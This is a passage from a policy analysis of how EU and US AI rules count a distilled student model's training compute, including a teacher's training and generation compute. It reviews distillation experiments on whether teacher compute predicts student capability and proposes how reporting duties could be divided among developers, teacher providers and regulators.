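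The second question is meant for systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For every move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search possible continuations and only about 10^11 to train its network on the result. Counting only the parameter updates would miss 99.8% of the total. The study includes the search because the search depended on the network's current state, and the resulting positions would have been much less useful for training a different network.

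For Tülu 405B, the test excludes most of the compute used by outside models. AllenAI collected answers from a pool of other models and from Tülu itself, then used grades to pair better answers with worse ones. Erben and colleagues count only the next step, in which Tülu was trained on the pairs using its frozen reference model, because another developer could reuse the answers, grades and pairs. The Commission's guidelines would also count the compute used to generate the answers, unless the data was public.

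The test doesn't fit one of the study's examples well. Erben and colleagues list distillation from a teacher's probabilities among the processes that depend on the student's current state. This is true when the student generates a text and the teacher then gives its probabilities for each token, because the text changes as the student learns. But a frozen teacher's output on a fixed set of documents doesn't depend on the student, so the second question would exclude that teacher's computation.

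For the student with two outside sources, the study's rule would remove the 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP that company B's model used to write text. The total would fall to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, at most 10% lower. The developer would also no longer need to guess the size of B's model, which matters more in practice than the lower total. But Recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data generation, so the Commission would have had trouble leaving it out altogether.

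The Commission uses a standard close to the study's for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, where it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. A teacher's probabilities enter the student's loss directly, so one could argue that computing them counts towards the threshold while generating training text doesn't. The guidelines don't address this question.

### The distillation loophole

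In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published a brief on measuring training compute. Casper and colleagues argue that its recommendations leave the distillation loophole open, and that standards that do so may be "highly limited in their effectiveness". The Commission's final text also excludes the compute used to train the teacher, though it counts the compute used to generate private data.

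The objection is strong with regard to capability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related techniques can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to a factor of about ten. At a factor of ten, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP without these techniques. The next section examines how well the evidence supports such figures.

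The practical objection to counting an outside teacher's training is that the student's developer couldn't estimate the total accurately enough to meet the Commission's standard. In the earlier example, the student used 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own and the teacher was trained with anything from 10^24 to 10^26. The highest possible total is 26 times the lowest, but a 30% margin of error allows a ratio of only 1.86. To count the teacher's training, the Commission would have to accept a much larger error, get the figure from the teacher's owner or set a default value.

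This reply doesn't work for a company's own teachers. DeepSeek, for instance, could look up the training compute of both R1 and V3. But the Commission excludes the training of all teachers used in distillation, whoever owns them. Limiting the exclusion to outside teachers would have closed the loophole where developers have the figures, but developers might then have preferred to use one another's models as teachers. Two companies with similar flagship models could each train a student on the other's, and neither would have to count the teacher's training.

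Other parts of the guidelines may cover some in-house cases, such as an "incognito" teacher that its developer never sells. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Training a commercial student could be such a process. If so, the developer would have duties for the hidden teacher itself, and the student's total would matter less. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities.

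### American laws

The thresholds in American laws and bills are higher, and their counting rules are much shorter. Pistillo and Villalobos found that Executive Order 14110 didn't address model reuse and left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, was more specific about fine-tuning. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

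California's SB 53, signed a year later, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or teacher models.

A developer who buys a competitor's answers doesn't modify the competitor's model, so the most natural reading is that neither the compute used to train the teacher nor the compute used to generate the answers counts. Generating training data is arguably part of training the student, but including it would rarely push a model over the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Even the high estimate for Alibaba's exchanges, 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is 6% of that threshold.

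The statute is harder to apply to reused weights. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power it has used or intends to use, and neither company has used more than 10^26 operations. On that reading, the model has no frontier developer. A court or regulator might instead attribute the first company's run to the second, since the law expressly includes the original training run in the model's total.

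The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered student models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The definition of distillation included training a smaller model on a larger model's output, so training on text from an API counted, provided the smaller model had capabilities similar or equivalent to the larger one's.

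This rule adds none of the teacher's compute to the student's total. The developer only needs to know whether the teacher is above the thresholds, which is easier to guess for a leading company's flagship model than an exact FLOP figure. At the 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar assumed earlier, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered student models well below the EU's threshold.

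The New York clause also avoids the endless inheritance described in the previous section, because the teacher has to be above the thresholds through its own training. A student that learns only from another student isn't covered, so a developer could get around the clause by putting a small intermediate model between the frontier teacher and the final student. A developer also can't be sure whether a student meets the requirement of similar capabilities until it has trained and tested the model.

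The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and amendments followed in 2026. The June 2025 clause is an example of how a legislature can cover distillation without a FLOP figure for the teacher, but because of these later changes, it may not be the wording that applies from January 2027.

### The three cases under each rule

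The table shows what a student's developer would have to count or check under each rule. The entries for the Frontier Model Forum rely on Casper and colleagues' account of its brief.

| Rule | Text bought through a competitor's API | Public dataset | Chain of several generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | Generation compute, including discarded outputs | Nothing | Generation compute of the last teacher if the data is private; all training behind reused weights |
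| EU consultation draft, April 2025 | Reasonable estimate of generation compute | Reasonable estimate of generation compute | Generation compute; training behind reused weights |
| Joint Research Centre study | Nothing for reusable text | Nothing | Nothing for earlier teachers of reusable text |
| Casper and colleagues | Generation compute; unclear for the teacher's training | Nothing, unless the developer recently released the data itself | Nothing behind open resources; unclear behind closed ones |
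| Frontier Model Forum brief | Teacher's training left out | Open resources left out | Teachers' training left out |
| California's SB 53 | Teacher not mentioned | Teacher not mentioned | Original training run and later modifications of a reused model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Whether the teacher is above the thresholds | Whether the teacher is above the thresholds | Only a direct teacher that is above the thresholds |

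No official rule clearly requires the student's developer to add an outside teacher's training compute to its total. The main disagreement is over generation compute, the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs. An API customer can usually estimate it well enough from its invoices.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine providers for breaching them in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and require changes or a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

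If a provider crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. A developer that uses an outside teacher is most likely to err by leaving out private generation compute or the training behind a base model. Leaving out the teacher's training is safe under the current guidelines. The Commission also expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so a developer that had to guess the size of a closed teacher should be able to show how it made the guess.

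Companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers many models that developers still use as teachers, including Llama 3.1 405B. It does not cover a student model released today, even if it covers the teacher.

The Commission has promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages developers to contact the AI Office while they are still training. That would be the sensible time to raise a doubtful case, such as a base model with no published training compute. A company that disagreed with the Commission's count could challenge it in the EU courts, which would have to interpret the Act itself and wouldn't be bound by the annex.

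## Whether a teacher's compute predicts what the student can do

Adding a teacher's training compute to the student's total makes sense only if teachers trained with more compute produce more capable students, and by a roughly predictable amount. Experiments so far show that students can gain a great deal from a good teacher, but that the teacher's strength poorly predicts how much they gain.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

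In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, so that the text itself would not confound the comparison.

In one set of experiments, six teachers each taught students of many sizes. In another, the team kept the students and the teachers' compute fixed, but gave some teachers more parameters and others more training tokens. For example, training a teacher with 1 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and so does training one with 6 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The two will generally have different losses, meaning that one predicts text better than the other.

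The team found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A regulator who knows just the teacher's compute therefore doesn't know the number that matters. In simplified form, the law that the team fitted is:

**L_S = L_T + M × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ**

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens. A, B and the exponents are constants. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, which brings its loss closer to the teacher's. M represents how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher's loss falls relative to the loss the student could have reached through ordinary training. The full law fitted the measured losses to within about 1%.

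A better teacher has a lower loss, but the difference between its loss and the student's is larger. Suppose the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2 (these numbers are invented). If the difference grows from 0.2 to 0.3, the student's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.5. If it grows to 0.5, the student's loss rises to 2.7. Researchers call it the capacity gap when a better teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in how well the two models learn, which is only partly a difference in size.

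### Charging the teacher's compute to the student

The study also asks how a developer with a fixed compute budget should spend it. Using the formulas from the first section, the budget is:

**Total = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T**

The three terms are own compute, generation compute and the teacher's training compute. The switches a and b are each 1 if the developer has to pay for that item and 0 if it doesn't. (The study uses a more exact cost per token, because attention takes a noticeable share of the compute in small models.)

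| Paid for besides own compute | Typical situation | Which gives the better student? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Many students share the cost of one teacher | Distillation, up to a certain amount of compute |
| Generation | The teacher already exists | Distillation, up to a certain amount of compute |
| Teacher's training | New teacher, with its probabilities stored for reuse | Ordinary training |
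| Both | New teacher for a single student | Ordinary training |

Ordinary training catches up with distillation later for larger students. If the developer supplies all the compute, including the teacher's training, and still wants to distil, the best way to divide it depends on the student's size and the total budget. For a student of up to about 3 billion parameters, most of a budget of 10^21 FLOP should go to training the teacher. With 10^25 FLOP, most should be divided equally between training the student and running the teacher. For a student above 10 billion parameters, a budget of 10^25 FLOP should be divided equally among training the teacher, running the teacher and training the student.

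If a regulator adds all of the teacher's training compute to the student's, a student with a total of 10^25 FLOP will be worse than an ordinary model of the same size trained with 10^25 FLOP, so full attribution overstates what the student can do. Counting only the student's own compute understates what the student can do if it gains from the teacher. That gain disappears once the student has trained on enough tokens, because ordinary training with the same own compute would then have produced a better model. An accurate correction would therefore have to shrink as the student's training gets longer, and eventually reach zero.

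These results measure how well the students predict text, not how well they solve problems. The training runs were also much smaller than those the EU's threshold is meant to cover. Even the largest model in the study, trained on the most tokens, would have used 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about 260 times less than the threshold of 10^25. The figures for larger budgets are extrapolations. The students were also trained on the teacher's probabilities, which most APIs don't provide.

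### When the better model is the worse teacher

For text alone, Guha and colleagues compared three teachers in the OpenThoughts project. They had each teacher answer the same kinds of questions, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 students on sets of 31,600 answers, and tested the students on eight benchmarks in maths, programming and science.

| Teacher | Student's average, programming questions | Student's average, maths questions |
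|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

The team concluded that a weaker model can be the better teacher. R1 outscores QwQ on several benchmarks, by 23 points on one set of science and maths problems, but QwQ's students had higher overall averages. R1's students still did better in science when trained on programming questions (46.5 against 44.6) and in programming when trained on maths questions (14.9 against 10.9).

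It is also a finding about benchmark scores rather than compute. DeepSeek reports that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so R1's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it started from V3's base weights. QwQ's took about 3.5 × 10^24, assuming a Qwen2.5 base and 18 trillion tokens. On these estimates, QwQ used slightly more pre-training compute than R1 even though it scored lower on benchmarks. Phi-4, at an assumed 10 trillion tokens, took only about 8 × 10^23, and its reasoning version was the worst teacher of the three. Three teachers are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison doesn't count against compute as a predictor of student performance in the way its headline result suggests.

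*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a later project by an overlapping team, gives stronger evidence that a model's own scores don't predict how well it teaches. The team had five teachers carry out software tasks step by step, then trained a separate 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 10,000 of each teacher's records, or traces. The scores below are the students' percentages on a test of fixing software faults and two tests of working in a computer terminal.

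| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the only closed model of the five, was the best at these tasks and by far the worst teacher. Providers of closed models often hide the reasoning behind an answer, and *The Distillation Game* (2026) finds that students learn less from a summary of a teacher's reasoning than from the full text. Part of GPT-5.3-Codex's poor result as a teacher may therefore come from how much of its reasoning the customer could see. If so, OpenAI's compute would matter less to the student than how much reasoning OpenAI chose to show.

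Among open teachers, too, the stronger model can produce the weaker student. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on the same questions scored 19.7 with Kimi-K3 as the teacher and 22.8 with a Qwen model, although Kimi-K3 itself scored higher (27.0 against 23.9). *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) tested ten models as teachers across several languages and found that neither size (known for nine of them) nor benchmark scores significantly predicted how well they taught. With so few models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

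One likely reason is that a student learns better from text that resembles its own. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student got worse after training on unedited answers from DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. When the student wrote parts of each answer and the teacher wrote the rest, the results were 3.45% and 16.79% better than with the teachers' answers alone. The teachers' training compute was the same in both cases.

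Some evidence points the other way. *ChartVerse* (2026), which trains models to read charts, found that 100,000 examples from a teacher with 235 billion parameters produced a better student than 600,000 from one with 30 billion. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compared three Gemini teachers and found that the best was the one that had done best on the training tasks. That teacher's student completed 36.2% of a separate set of web tasks, against 27.0% for the student of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. A teacher's skill at the exact task may therefore predict the student's performance better than the teacher's general strength does, but a regulator can't infer that skill from a FLOP count.

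Nearly all of these experiments compare strong models with other strong models, which makes compute look less important than it is. Nobody would expect a model trained with 10^20 FLOP to write useful solutions to competition problems. A good teacher probably requires some minimum amount of training compute, but above that minimum, other differences decide which model teaches best.

### Large gains from very little text

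Some projects get results from so few examples that generating them takes almost no compute. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 of 59,000 samples to train a reasoning model. That model began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, according to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025). Guha and colleagues cite s1 as an example of a model improved by better data, with an otherwise ordinary training method.

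A deliberately high estimate of its generation compute assumes that the teacher wrote an answer for all 59,000 samples, that each answer had 30,000 tokens, and that the teacher had a trillion active parameters:

**59,000 answers × 30,000 tokens × 2 × 1 trillion parameters ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP**

This is 0.035% of the EU's threshold and about 0.1% of the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the student's base model (again assuming 18 trillion tokens). The 1,000 answers that the project kept account for only 6 × 10^19 FLOP.

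In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues trained a student on fewer than 920 examples. The student reasoned better than both its base model and models trained directly from that base with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores.

The same pattern holds for a finished, released model. Raoof and colleagues trained OpenThinkerAgent-32B on 100,000 traces from GLM 4.7, which raised the underlying Qwen3 model's average score on seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. Generating the traces took about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming 32,768 tokens per trace (the limit in the project's smaller experiments) and a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. That is less than 0.01% of the threshold, so a rule that counts only generation compute would barely reflect the near doubling of the score.

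A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics that wasn't already in a 32-billion-parameter model's pre-training data. They may mainly teach the student to work through a problem at length before answering, using knowledge from its own pre-training. The student therefore didn't necessarily gain abilities from the teacher that would otherwise take trillions of tokens of training to learn.

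*The Distillation Game* gives a hint that a teacher's text can draw out what the student already knows. On a test of school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions with bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked solutions from Gemini, Claude or GPT models. A student that learns to give only the final number has no room to calculate, so some of the difference probably reflects a change in how it answers. On a harder test, the student went from 1% to 11% with bare answers, and only to between 12% and 16% with worked solutions. To the extent that the teacher's text draws out existing knowledge, the compute behind the new ability was spent on the student's original training, which the regulator has already counted.

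### How much of the result belongs to the teacher

Few studies separate the outside teacher's contribution from the rest of a model's training. Raoof and colleagues come closest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without GLM 4.7's traces, and with and without reinforcement learning. The figures are average scores on the same three tests used in the comparison of five teachers.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
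|---|---|---|
| Without the teacher's traces | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| With the teacher's traces | 15.1 | 21.7 |

The two methods together added 19.0 points. The traces alone added 12.4 points, or 65% of the total, but leaving them out of the full recipe would reduce the gain by 18.1 points, or 95%. Both percentages are correct measures of the teacher's contribution. They differ because reinforcement learning achieved little unless the student had first been trained on the traces.

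The starting score also exaggerates the gain, because the untrained model performed poorly with the software it had to act through. With the best software for each model, the score on seven benchmarks rose from 10.2 to 27.9. The team didn't vary the base model, so the experiment doesn't show how much either method's results depended on Qwen3's own pre-training.

Two people who build such models describe the teacher's role in a similar way but give it less weight. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers use outside models mainly to seed behaviour early on, and that this is becoming less important as they scale up reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), writing from the AI company Zyphra, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that teachers' text mostly provides a "cold start" and that the real leaps in ability come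 later. The table supports their account of the order of training, but it also shows that a cold start can improve a model far more than its early place in that order suggests, at least when the model is small.

Later training can also erase the difference between teachers on one benchmark but not on another. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, students of GLM-5.2 and of the Qwen model were 3 points apart before reinforcement learning and almost equal after it (24.5 and 24.6). On a second benchmark, they still scored 9.1 and 13.8 after reinforcement learning. The teacher's measured contribution therefore depends on which test the evaluator uses and when.

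### Why full disclosure would not supply a conversion rate

Even if every developer published its training compute, a regulator could not convert a teacher's compute into an estimate of what the student can do. The teacher's owner spent that compute on everything the model can do, including languages, subjects and skills that the student's developer never asked about. Disclosure was also rare in 2025, when Erben and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was the only developer of recent reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods or of how it divided its compute.

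In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, the choice of tasks affected the student's scores more than the choice of teacher. Raoof and colleagues used one teacher, GLM 4.7, on tasks from 95 different sources, with the same student model and the same number of examples. The students' average scores ranged from 2.0 to 18.8, while the best and worst of the five teachers were less than 7 points apart. A formula based only on the teacher's compute would give all 95 students the same credit. To predict how they differ, a regulator would also need to know which tasks the developer chose, how well the text suited the student and what training came afterwards. It would be simpler for the developer to train the student and test it.

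The kind of compute matters as well as the amount. Epoch AI, which is guessing that the reasoning model o1 was built on GPT-4o, estimates that the conversion took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Yet it raised the model's score on a set of hard science questions from 48% to 77%. The same compute spent on more pre-training would have changed little. Two teachers with nearly equal totals can therefore differ greatly in what they can teach. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares the students of two 8-billion-parameter teachers, only one of them a reasoning model. The reasoning model's students scored 75.1 for their summaries. The other's scored 56.9, no better than a student with no teacher.

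This argument rules out any fixed rate for crediting a teacher's compute to its student, including a set fraction passed on at each generation. Zero is also a fixed rate, and the argument doesn't show that the teacher contributes nothing.

### The case for counting the teacher anyway

Epoch AI objects to leaving out the teacher's compute because this makes compute a less accurate sign of capability. If a student gains more ability from each FLOP than an ordinary model does, and the regulator counts only the student's FLOP, the regulator will underestimate what the student can do. The models underestimated in this way are always those trained with a teacher.

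Its example is DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. On those figures, the student's own compute would be too low by a factor of about 30. But DistilBERT's makers also copied some of the teacher's layers into the student at the start, which makes the case less clear. The teacher's training would count anyway under the EU's rule for reused weights.

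The results for text are better evidence. OpenThinkerAgent-32B nearly doubled its score while its counted compute barely changed, which makes it hard to argue that leaving out the teacher is harmless. Epoch AI is right about the direction of the error for students like this one. But the scaling-law study finds that the advantage of learning from a teacher disappears when a student trains for long enough, so the claim has limits.

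None of the experiments described here tested the size of the error, which Pistillo and Villalobos put at a factor of up to ten for text. To test it, a researcher would have to train the same student without a teacher until it matched the distilled one, and then compare the two amounts of compute. A factor of ten is plausible for some students and some tasks, but a regulator has no basis for applying it to all of them. Epoch AI doesn't offer a factor of its own, and says researchers still don't understand well how each source of compute contributes to capability.

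How much the error matters depends on which models a threshold is supposed to catch. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. A small student of a leading model is unlikely to be among them, so its low count matters little for that purpose. If lawmakers instead want to find every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, they would miss a low-compute student that has learned it from an outside teacher. They would learn more from testing the student than from any estimate of the teacher's FLOP.

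## Who should report

Under the EU's guidelines, the student's developer should report a total that includes generation compute, even if another company ran the teacher and only that company knows the teacher's size. If a rule also counted the teacher's training, the developer would depend even more on other companies' figures. Lawmakers could therefore assign part of the reporting duty to the teacher's provider, the publisher of a dataset, the company that hosts or resells the teacher, or the regulator.

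| Candidate | What it knows | What it could report | Why it might misreport or refuse | Can EU law reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's developer | Own compute, tokens bought, usually the teacher's name | All of these | To stay below a threshold or hide a breach of contract | Yes, if it offers the student in the EU |
| Teacher's provider | The teacher's size and training compute, tokens per account | Compute for each version of the teacher | Trade secrets, rivalry with its customers | Yes, if it offers the teacher in the EU |
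| Dataset's publisher | The teacher and the rejected drafts, if it kept records | A short description of how it made the data | Lack of time or money, wish to stay anonymous | Not under the rules for model providers |
| Host or reseller | Customers, tokens, chip-hours | Token totals and hardware use | Promises of confidentiality to customers | Unclear |
| Regulator | What the others file, plus its own tests | An estimate of the total | Too few staff, fear of a court challenge | Bound by the powers its own law gives it |

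### What each party can contribute

Only the student's developer knows which text went into which student. The teacher's provider can see the answers it sends, but not whether the customer trained a model on them or showed them to users of an app. So any report has to start with the student's developer. EU law can usually reach a foreign developer that offers its model in the EU, because the Act requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

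The teacher's provider has the figures that the student's developer lacks, and it could file them once for all its customers. It might overstate the teacher's size to push rivals' students towards the threshold. But the number of active parameters, N, also appears in the formula for the teacher's own training compute. If the provider doubled N, the regulator would expect its reported training compute to double too, unless the provider also understated the number of training tokens.

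A dataset's publisher may be the only one who knows how many drafts it rejected. But publishers are often students or volunteers, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on those who provide models, not datasets. Record-keeping is poor even for models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the usual page of documentation. If publishing a dataset brought legal duties, some people would post their data anonymously or not at all.

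Hosts matter because many customers don't buy from the teacher's owner. Any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell its answers, and the owner then has no record of the tokens. Such a host has everything it needs to calculate generation compute, whereas a reseller of a closed model may know only the number of tokens and the price.

Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud companies' billing and performance data to check what developers report about training runs. A large training run is fairly easy to recognise because it keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks. Generating text for a student model is harder to spot because it looks like any other use of a chatbot, and a customer can spread it over several hosts. Erben and colleagues also find it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand cloud companies' data, and note that about 75% of data centres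 are outside Europe.

Instead of relying on the other parties' figures, the regulator could look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which is one check that Erben and colleagues propose. A student of a strong teacher may well stand out this way, even if its developer has hidden the teacher. But so may a model with an improved training method, or one whose developer under-reported its own compute. The regulator can use the check to decide where to ask questions, but not to work out the teacher's compute.

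### What the EU's forms ask

Some of this information already has to reach the public or the authorities.

| Channel | Who receives it | What it contains about an outside teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Everyone | The teacher's name, in some cases |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No entry for the teacher's training compute is evident |
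| Documentation for downstream providers | Companies that build the model into their products | Not meant for companies that train on the model's outputs |
| Notification that a model meets the 10^25 threshold | European Commission | Generation compute, as part of the student's total |
| Answers to information requests | European Commission | Depends on the request |

The public summary is the only reporting channel with questions specifically about distillation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-weight models, to publish one. One of its stated aims is to help companies understand how others have used their models, particularly through distillation.

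The template's section on synthetic data covers text that the developer created, or had created on its behalf, to train directly on another model's outputs. This includes a model's feedback during reinforcement learning, so a developer whose student model learned from a competitor's grades would have to name the model that gave them. The developer must name each general-purpose model on the market that it used and link to that model's own summary if there is one. It must also give information about other models, including its own unreleased ones, so the section should include some information about even an "incognito" teacher.

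The section doesn't cover how many tokens the teacher produced or how much compute it used. It also leaves out models that only clean or enrich data. Phi-4's cleaning of web pages for NVIDIA's Nano 12B would probably not have required an entry, though turning the pages into dialogues arguably would have.

Public datasets go in another section, even if a model wrote them. The developer has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If OpenThoughts3 has 12 billion tokens, as assumed earlier, the developer would have to name it only if the student trained on less than 400 billion tokens of public text. A developer that used more public text can describe its smaller datasets in general terms, without naming a teacher.

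Even for a large dataset, the form asks for the name and a link, but not the model that generated it. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its Apertus 1.5 models, lists two of NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets. The entry for one describes filtered web pages and names no model. To find out whether a model generated part of that dataset, a reader has to check NVIDIA's documentation.

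A teacher's summary can sometimes help estimate its training compute. The Swiss institute states that it used 17 trillion tokens of text, and the largest Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters. If that model was trained on all the text once, its training took about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. But the institute volunteered the exact number, when the form only required it to tick "more than 10 trillion", which would have given a lower limit of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The next range down runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. The provider of a closed teacher may also not publish the parameter count.

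Providers have also been slow to publish summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Open Future complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that three companies released models without a summary although they had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to publishing one. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab later counted 39 and gave most of them a C for transparency. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* puts the number at 80 and cites a press report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

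The technical documentation is confidential and more useful for counting compute. Erben and colleagues quote an annex to the Act that requires it to state "the computational resources used to train the model", along with training time and energy use. The AI Office can therefore ask a teacher's provider for the teacher's training compute. The Code of Practice has a documentation form to help signatories meet this duty. Since the duty concerns a provider's own model, the form presumably covers that model's compute and not an outside teacher's.

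Many teacher models fall outside the documentation duty because the European Commission exempts free and open-source models that meet certain conditions, unless they pose systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore have no documentation to request for an open teacher trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A documented compute figure can also be incomplete, because the Commission's definition of training compute leaves out the compute used to generate training data for models below the systemic-risk level.

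The developer of a student model has no right to see any of this. The Act requires providers to give documentation to downstream providers, but the Commission explains that they need it to integrate the model into their own products. Training on a model's outputs isn't integrating the model. A developer that also builds the teacher into a product is entitled to documentation for that purpose, but the documentation needn't include the compute figure prepared for the authorities.

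### Text made in-house, commissioned or bought

Erben and colleagues argue that a counting method shouldn't create "artificial distinctions" between companies that generate synthetic data themselves and companies that acquire it. Both train on the same kind of text. The study would leave out generation compute for both companies, whereas the Commission's guidelines count it for both if the data is private.

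The template for the public summary is less consistent. A developer has to name the teacher if it generates text through an API or pays a contractor to generate it. But if it buys a finished private dataset, it reports the dataset in a different section, where it gives the name only if that is publicly known and otherwise gives a general description, which may say the data is synthetic. A developer can therefore keep its teacher out of the summary by buying text that someone else has already generated.

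What a developer knows about the teacher can affect the compute total it reports. Suppose two developers each train a student with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of their own compute, using the same 5 trillion tokens from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. Generating the tokens took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the true total for each student is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. The first developer ran the teacher itself and has the logs. The second bought the text from a broker who didn't say which model wrote it. If the second developer leaves out the generation compute because it doesn't know the amount, it reports 9 × 10^24 for an identical student, which is below the threshold.

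Equal treatment therefore requires the buyer to get the same information as the maker. The law could require the buyer to state the teacher's name, the dates and the number of tokens generated, including rejected drafts. Buyers would then have to demand these details in their contracts. This would also put pressure on sellers not covered by the EU's rules for model providers, who would lose customers if they refused. The rule wouldn't help with datasets sold before it existed, or with a seller who lies.

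### Dividing the duty

No single party has all the figures, but two of them together usually do. A law could split the work as follows:

1. The student's developer reports the teacher's name, the dates on which it used the teacher, and the tokens that the teacher read and wrote, including discarded answers.
2. The teacher's provider confidentially files the active parameters and training compute of each version it has offered, with the dates on which customers could use it.
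3. The regulator matches the dates to the versions, calculates the generation compute and adds it to the student's own compute.

The developer's part could take the form of the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose. They compare these to the records that companies file with financial regulators, and want a separate entry for each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. For a purchase of text from an outside teacher, the entry might look like this:

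| Item that Casper and colleagues ask for | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The activity and its purpose | Buying worked solutions to train the student in programming |
| Use of open resources | None; the teacher is a closed model |
| Whether the activity served only to reduce risk | No |
| Basis for any estimate | Token counts from invoices; the teacher's size is unknown |
| Calculation | 2 × the teacher's parameters × 1.2 trillion tokens |
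| Final compute and cost | Cost from invoices; compute for the regulator to complete |

In their version, the developer would fill in the last line with its own estimate and justify it. Under the divided duty, the regulator instead calculates the amount from the provider's figures.

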